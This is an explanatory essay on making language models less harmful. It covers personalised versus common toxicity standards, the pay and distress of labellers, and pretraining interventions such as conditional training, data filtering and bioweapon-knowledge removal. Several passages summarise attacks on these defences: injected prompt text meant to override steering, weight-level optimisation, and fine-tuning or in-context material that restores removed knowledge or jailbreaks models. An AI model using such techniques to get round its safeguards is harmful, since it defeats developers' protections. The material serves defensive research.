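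The researchers tested seven methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Some changed the prompt, some adjusted the model's activations or token probabilities as it wrote, and some picked the most suitable of several finished answers. For each prompt, they compared the toxicity scores of the model's answer with those of the answer the user had liked best. All seven methods narrowed the gap between the two, by 28% to 47% on average.

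Adding safety instructions and examples to the prompt, selected for the type of toxicity the user seemed to mind most, gave the best result. But this method was among the worst at reducing the kinds of toxicity each user was sensitive to. Much of its success came from making the text milder for everyone, and it lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge. Adjusting the activations reduced the distance by only 35%, but the changes were better matched to the individual. In one demographic group, an intervention made the match worse.

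### One standard or several?

The best argument for a common standard is that a model's output can affect people other than the user. Someone who wants a model to write racist abuse may be happy with the result, but the target of the abuse had no say in the settings. The findings on racist beliefs make this a practical problem. A system that learned each user's tolerance from their ratings would filter anti-Black text least for the users least likely to see anything wrong with it.

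A common standard is also easier to check. A developer can test one set of rules thoroughly and publish the results, while a model with a thousand personal settings might behave badly under a few that nobody tried. And a record of what offends each user could reveal their religion, politics or sexuality to anyone who obtained it.

No standard is neutral between people who disagree, and using a single one means treating some people's taste as everyone's. Much of the disagreement is about matters like swearing, where one user's choice doesn't harm anyone else. In Sap's study, people with more traditional values found vulgar posts more offensive, and there is no good reason to make them and everyone else read the same language. Ouyang and colleagues say it is impossible to train one system that matches everybody's preferences. They suggest models that different groups could adapt, but warn that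 these might still affect people outside the group.

One way to combine the two approaches is to set common limits on harm to other people and leave the rest to the user, which Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale discuss as "personalisation within bounds". This seems right for clear cases, such as bomb instructions and mild profanity. It doesn't settle the cases in between, because people also disagree about what counts as harm to others, such as whether a joke about a religion is an attack or a matter of taste.

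Chehbouni and colleagues recommend treating each type of harm separately, with its own data and expertise, instead of grouping them all under "harmless". In Anthropic's data, a question about alphabet soup counts as much as a prompt about violent crime. With separate datasets, a developer could at least apply a single standard to crime while allowing several standards for manners.

### Pay and distress

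Labelers' working lives are harder to study than their disagreements. The 19 contractors who answered OpenAI's survey on the InstructGPT project mostly enjoyed the task, thought the pay was fair and appreciated the contact with the researchers, though some found the work repetitive. The survey's anonymity should have encouraged honesty, but fewer than half of the contractors responded, and those who disliked the job may have been less likely to do so. Ganguli and colleagues also reported that the red-team workers they surveyed generally enjoyed the task and had few strong negative feelings about it.

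In January 2023, TIME reported that workers in Kenya employed by the outsourcing company Sama took home roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour for labelling text for OpenAI. The text included graphic descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder and torture. OpenAI wanted the labels for a tool that would detect such text. The workers TIME interviewed described lasting mental harm and inadequate counselling. Sama disputed parts of their account, including how many passages they had to read in a shift.

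These reports are compatible because they describe different jobs. InstructGPT's labelers mainly judged ordinary writing and answers to questions, and few prompts were about sensitive subjects. Anthropic's red-team workers saw harmful replies, but they chose the subject and wrote the attacks themselves, so they could avoid subjects they found unbearable. The Kenyan workers had to read what the company gave them, and the material was disturbing because the detection tool needed examples of it. A survey of people doing the first two jobs is therefore poor evidence about the third.

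Pay also varied widely. PRISM's participants earned £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. Goyal and colleagues relied on an outside company's assurance that raters received at least the local minimum wage. A minimum wage protects workers little where it is very low, and a researcher who deals only with a contractor may not know how much the workers receive.

To protect their raters, Goyal's team also limited comments with a Perspective toxicity score above 0.6 to 30% of the total, offered a chat room where raters could discuss the work, and told raters that the pools were based on their identities. The limit was especially important because African American and LGBTQ raters were reading comments about their own groups. Asking people with direct experience of abuse to identify it can improve the labels, but it also exposes them to more of it.

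A developer can't apply the same limit when the purpose is to recognise the worst text. It can still shorten shifts, let workers skip passages, and pay for counselling that they have time to use. Replacing some human labels with AI feedback also reduces how much they have to read, though people still have to check the model's judgements on the most serious material.

Workers have begun to organise over these conditions. In April 2025, unions representing content moderators, who do similar work for social media companies, launched a global alliance in Nairobi to press for better pay and mental-health care.

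## Does it work better to intervene during pretraining?

Developers usually let a model learn to imitate everything in its pretraining text, then train it not to imitate the worst parts. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) argue that it is better never to teach the model to imitate those parts. They cite evidence that large language models are slow to forget their training data, and that larger ones are slower. This fits the finding that preference training mostly bypasses a model's ability to write toxic text instead of removing it.

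Korbak and colleagues kept offensive text in the pretraining data and changed what the model learns from it. They didn't delete the text because they expected the model to lose useful skills without it.

### Marking sentences as good or bad

Their best method overall was conditional training. A classifier scores every sentence in the pretraining text, and a program puts a marker meaning "good" or "bad" in front of it, depending on the score. The model then learns to predict the markers and the sentences together:

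loss = − Σᵢ log p(cᵢ, xᵢ | c₁, x₁, …, cᵢ₋₁, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is a sentence and cᵢ is its marker. To use the model, a developer starts the text with the good marker. The model has still learned the words and facts in the bad sentences, but it has learned to predict such sentences after the bad marker.

Bayes' rule gives the ideal result:

p(x | good) = p(x) × P(good | x) / P(good)

In the earlier example of a complaint about a late parcel, an uncorrected model gives the polite reply 50% of the time, the evasive one 30% and the insult 20%. If the classifier marks every insult as bad, the good marker reduces the insult's probability to zero and raises the others to 62.5% and 37.5%. If the classifier misses one insult in 20, the insult's probability is 1.2%. Under the ideal solution for preference training, the insult's probability never reaches zero, but the polite reply becomes more likely relative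 to the evasive one, which two markers for offensiveness can't achieve. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), treats both methods as Bayesian inference, in which evidence about people's preferences updates the probabilities of an ordinary language model.

Korbak and colleagues pretrained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text, and scored its sentences for toxicity with Detoxify. Each model wrote 4,096 short texts without a prompt. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after standard pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, about 13 times lower. The conditionally trained model did about as well as the standard one on tests of language understanding. When InstructGPT wrote prompts to provoke the models, conditional training still reduced toxicity up to tenfold, although the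 scores kept rising through all ten rounds of attack.

To compare this with later correction, the researchers took the standard model after 50% or 90% of its pretraining and used the classifier's scores only for the remaining tokens, roughly 1.6 billion or 330 million. Neither version became as harmless as the model trained with markers from the start, and the version with less fine-tuning did worse. The paper shows these toxicity results only as curves. In a parallel experiment on leaking personal data such as email addresses, the scores were 0.0013 with markers from the start, 0.0018 with the longer fine-tuning and 0.0023 with the shorter.

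The experiment doesn't separate the effect of earlier feedback from the effect of more feedback. The model with markers from the start learned from scores on all 3.32 billion tokens, while the others had scores on half or a tenth of them. Korbak and colleagues say the result is closely tied to the quantity of feedback. But developers normally devote far less than a tenth of training to fine-tuning, so the comparison favored fine-tuning in that respect.

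The comparison was also with supervised fine-tuning, not RLHF. The researchers tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because it did worse than supervised fine-tuning. Korbak limits the claim to that comparison in the thesis. The models had less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, and reinforcement learning may work better on a model that already writes well. No person judged any of the text. Detoxify both supplied the training scores and graded the results, so a model that learned to write insults Detoxify misses would have looked harmless.

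### A control that the text can't overwrite

A conditionally trained model can still write offensive text when the bad marker is in its prompt. A company can strip that marker from its users' messages, but anyone who downloads the model can type it in.

*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from two markers to 844 features of the coming passage, derived from the activations of one of Google's Gemma models. The paper's 3-billion-parameter model has a separate encoder that receives a list of features the next passage should or shouldn't have. The part that writes text can read the encoder's output, but nothing in the text can change that output. An instruction hidden in a user's message can therefore compete with the requested features but can't replace them. With so many features available, developers also don't have to decide before pretraining which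 few qualities they will want to control.

The researchers set the model to include a given concept in its answers, then had an attacker add text to the prompt meant to make it drop the concept. When another language model wrote the attacks, the model kept 92% of its original score for the concept, compared with 26% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 3B steered by an ordinary instruction.

That contrast exaggerates the benefit of pretraining, because Qwen had not been trained on the researchers' examples of steering. Pythia 2.8B, which had ordinary pretraining and then supervised fine-tuning on those examples, kept 85%. The gap was wider when the attacker could optimise the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, which requires access to its weights. The new model then kept 81%, while the fine-tuned Pythia models kept 33–42%. Attacks that wrote directly into the middle of the network weakened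 the new method about as much as they weakened the older methods.

These tests measure whether a wanted concept stays in an answer, which is easier to check than whether an unwanted insult stays out. The method also requires a lot of computation. Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling enough text to pretrain without repeating any would take about half as much computation as the pretraining itself.

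### The cost of leaving toxic text out

Korbak and colleagues found that filtering was a strong competitor on toxicity but came with a loss of skill. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) studied this loss at a larger scale in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on web text after removing documents that Perspective API scored above various thresholds, then fine-tuned every model in the same way on a range of question-answering tasks.

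| Documents removed | Text kept | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| The least toxic (below 0.06) | 92% | +1.7% |

*Average change compared with a model trained on all the text (Longpre and colleagues).*

Heavier filtering of toxic documents made the models write less toxic text but also made them worse at recognising toxic text, even after fine-tuning for that task. The models that recognised it best on every dataset were those whose developers had removed the least toxic documents instead of the most toxic ones. This matters to anyone building a moderation tool from a language model.

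Longpre and colleagues point out that part of the loss in question answering may come from having less text. That can't be the only influence, because a filter for low-quality writing removed more than half the text and still improved the average score by 0.7%. Removing text at random would show how much the quantity matters. Some toxic documents are also high in quality. Among the sources in the Pile, books scored highest for toxicity and near the top for quality, since a well-edited novel can contain a lot of swearing and sex.

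### When toxic text helps

Longpre and colleagues measured toxic writing in base models, which most users never see. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied what happens after developers try to reduce a model's toxicity. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus from 0% to 25% posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic.

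| Treatment | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 |

*Toxicity of the models' continuations from 0 to 100, scored by Perspective API (Li and colleagues).*

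Training on 4chan text made the untreated model more toxic, but after every treatment, the model trained on 4chan text was less toxic than the one trained without it. Steering shifts the model's activations away from a toxic direction as it generates text, here in 30 attention heads. Stronger steering reduced the 4chan model's ToxiGen score to 2.63 but made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text.

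Most of the paper concerns instructions and steering, and those results may not carry over to preference training. The DPO test is more relevant. DPO barely reduced toxicity in the model pretrained without 4chan text, but it cut the RealToxicityPrompts score by more than two-thirds in the model pretrained with 10% 4chan text. The comparisons came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI feedback, so this was not a test of human preferences. After supervised fine-tuning, the model pretrained on 4chan text scored only about two points lower than the one pretrained without it.

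Li and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen little toxic text represents toxicity along directions shared with unrelated concepts, so pushing the model away from toxicity disturbs those concepts too. With more examples, toxicity gets a more distinct direction, which is easier to suppress. In a toy model with four-number activations, increasing the share of a rare pattern in the training data made its direction more distinct. In the real models, probes for toxicity were more accurate after training on 4chan, though only by about one percentage point on average.

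The 4chan models were also trained on more text in total, and more casual conversation, than the models they were compared with. Adding the same quantity of polite forum posts instead would show whether the toxicity itself was responsible. More 4chan data also didn't always help. With DPO, toxicity was lowest at 10% or 15% and rose again at 20%. The researchers also report better resistance to jailbreaks under strong steering, where attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time instead of 46%, but with 200 prompts a difference of that size could easily be chance.

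Despite its title, the paper is fairly close to Korbak's position. Both studies train the model on toxic text, and the disagreement is over whether that text needs to be labelled as toxic during pretraining. Li and colleagues tried two older methods that label each sentence's toxicity in pretraining. These roughly halved the ToxiGen score of the model trained without 4chan text, but reduced its RealToxicityPrompts score by at most three points. The labels were probably applied to the filtered web text, which contained little toxic text to label, so this was probably a weak test of labelling.

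### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Filtering works much better against specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tried to prevent them from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In another version, used for the final stage of pretraining, a small classifier checked the documents flagged by the blocklist and kept those it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1% as much computation as the training.

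The test used multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology and genetic engineering. These questions were too easy to guess, since always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%. So O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version in which the model scored each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

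Intervening during pretraining helps most with open-weight models, which anyone can train further. According to O'Brien and colleagues, a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer can undo existing safeguards added after pretraining. Their models pretrained on filtered data still had little knowledge of the relevant biology after 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of it. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly disabled circuit breaking, a post-training defence that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous subjects, but it did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

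Ten thousand fine-tuning steps is not much for an attacker who can already run a hundred. Finding good training text may be harder, since the dataset and tests used in this experiment cost more than $200,000 to make. An attacker can also put the missing information in the prompt, and filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped against that, but no defence held when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. A company could use the same weakness in its own service by giving a filtered model access to the withheld documents only when the model is working for a trusted researcher.

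O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false biology to make relearning harder, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. None of their models had been trained to follow instructions, and multiple-choice scores only roughly measure a model's ability to help with a weapon. Several leading developers have said they filter pretraining text for harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues found none that gave precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

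### Does the timing itself matter?

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, separated the effect of training early from the effect of training more, which Korbak's experiment could not do. They wrote a constitution for an assistant and had a Qwen model write first-person comments, as that assistant, on how pretraining documents relate to the constitution's values. The comments average 53 tokens and cover about 10% of the documents, including everything a classifier rated as harmful and an equally large sample of harmless text.

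The researchers trained one model with the comments throughout pretraining and a second with the same comments only near the end. Both were trained to predict exactly the same tokens overall. Other models had no comments in their training data, and for one of these the researchers also filtered out the harmful documents. All the models then had the same supervised fine-tuning on answers written in the assistant's voice.

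Early comments helped the models follow the constitution and choose the safer action in moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI must decide whether to report faked results in the trial of a life-saving drug. Among models with 3 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens, those given early comments chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than those given late ones. For smaller models trained on a fifth as much text, the difference was about 4 points. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the small experiments elsewhere in this research may understate what early training can do.

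Comments added late in training helped the model resist jailbreaks as well as early ones did, or slightly better, and both worked better than filtering. Refusing a disguised request seems to depend on what the model learned recently, while its choices in unfamiliar dilemmas depend more on what it learned at the start. The researchers measured those choices by the probabilities the model gave to the listed options, because models this small often hedged or refused when writing freely. A higher probability for the honest option doesn't guarantee that the model will behave honestly.

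Early training also needed the right post-training to have its full effect. When the fine-tuning used ordinary answers instead of ones written in the assistant's voice, little of the advantage in the dilemmas appeared. Minder and colleagues argue that this is because fine-tuning has to attach the assistant to the character learned in pretraining. To test this, they removed all fine-tuning examples that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model with early comments still cited that article at 21% of its normal rate, while the model without comments never did.

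Later training weakened the result. After fine-tuning on chemistry lessons, the success rate of one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, whether or not the model had seen early comments. The models' choices in dilemmas also got worse, but models that had seen early comments still chose better than those that hadn't. Mixing 3,000 safety examples with 60,000 chemistry examples brought the success rate back to about 2%.

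Minder and colleagues leave open whether the character would survive reinforcement learning. Castillo and colleagues also stopped at supervised fine-tuning. Of these studies, only Li's DPO test shows how a change in pretraining affects later preference training, and it used small models and AI labels.

### Styles of speech and dangerous facts

O'Brien and colleagues propose a distinction between propensities and knowledge that reconciles much of this evidence. Toxicity and willingness to go along with harmful requests are propensities, or tendencies to respond in a certain way, and don't require precise knowledge. Knowing how to modify a virus depends on exact facts that appear in a small part of the pretraining text.

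A model needs to recognise a style to avoid it. If a user writes "go back where you came from", a model that has never seen the phrase used as an insult may answer with travel advice. Even if every crude document is removed, a model can still learn rudeness from ordinary text, since an insult takes only a few common words. Dangerous biology is different because a model can recognise a question about it and decline without knowing the answer. If somebody gets past the refusal, a model that lacks the facts can only guess.

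The distinction explains why filtering held up against fine-tuning in the biology experiment but not reliably in models filtered for toxic and generally harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of those models, which another team had made, and found that they were not consistently harder to fine-tune into misbehaving than unfiltered ones. The distinction also fits one of Minder's smaller experiments, in which critical comments on harmful documents did little to help the model follow the constitution when it read the documents but was not trained to predict them. Apparently the model had to learn the harmful text to benefit from the comments.

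This is still a hypothesis, as O'Brien and colleagues say. No study covered here filtered a style and a body of facts out of the same text and then attacked the resulting models in the same way. Many facts also have good uses, such as warning people about household chemicals, and a virologist may need the documents that the filter removed. Filtering is easiest to justify for facts that few people need and that could do great damage.

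Developers also have to choose filters and markers before they know how the finished model will behave, and correcting a mistake can mean another pretraining run. If a toxicity classifier wrongly flagged "I am a gay man", the error would affect every later stage of training. That is a good reason to leave questions of manners mostly to post-training, since people disagree about them and standards change.
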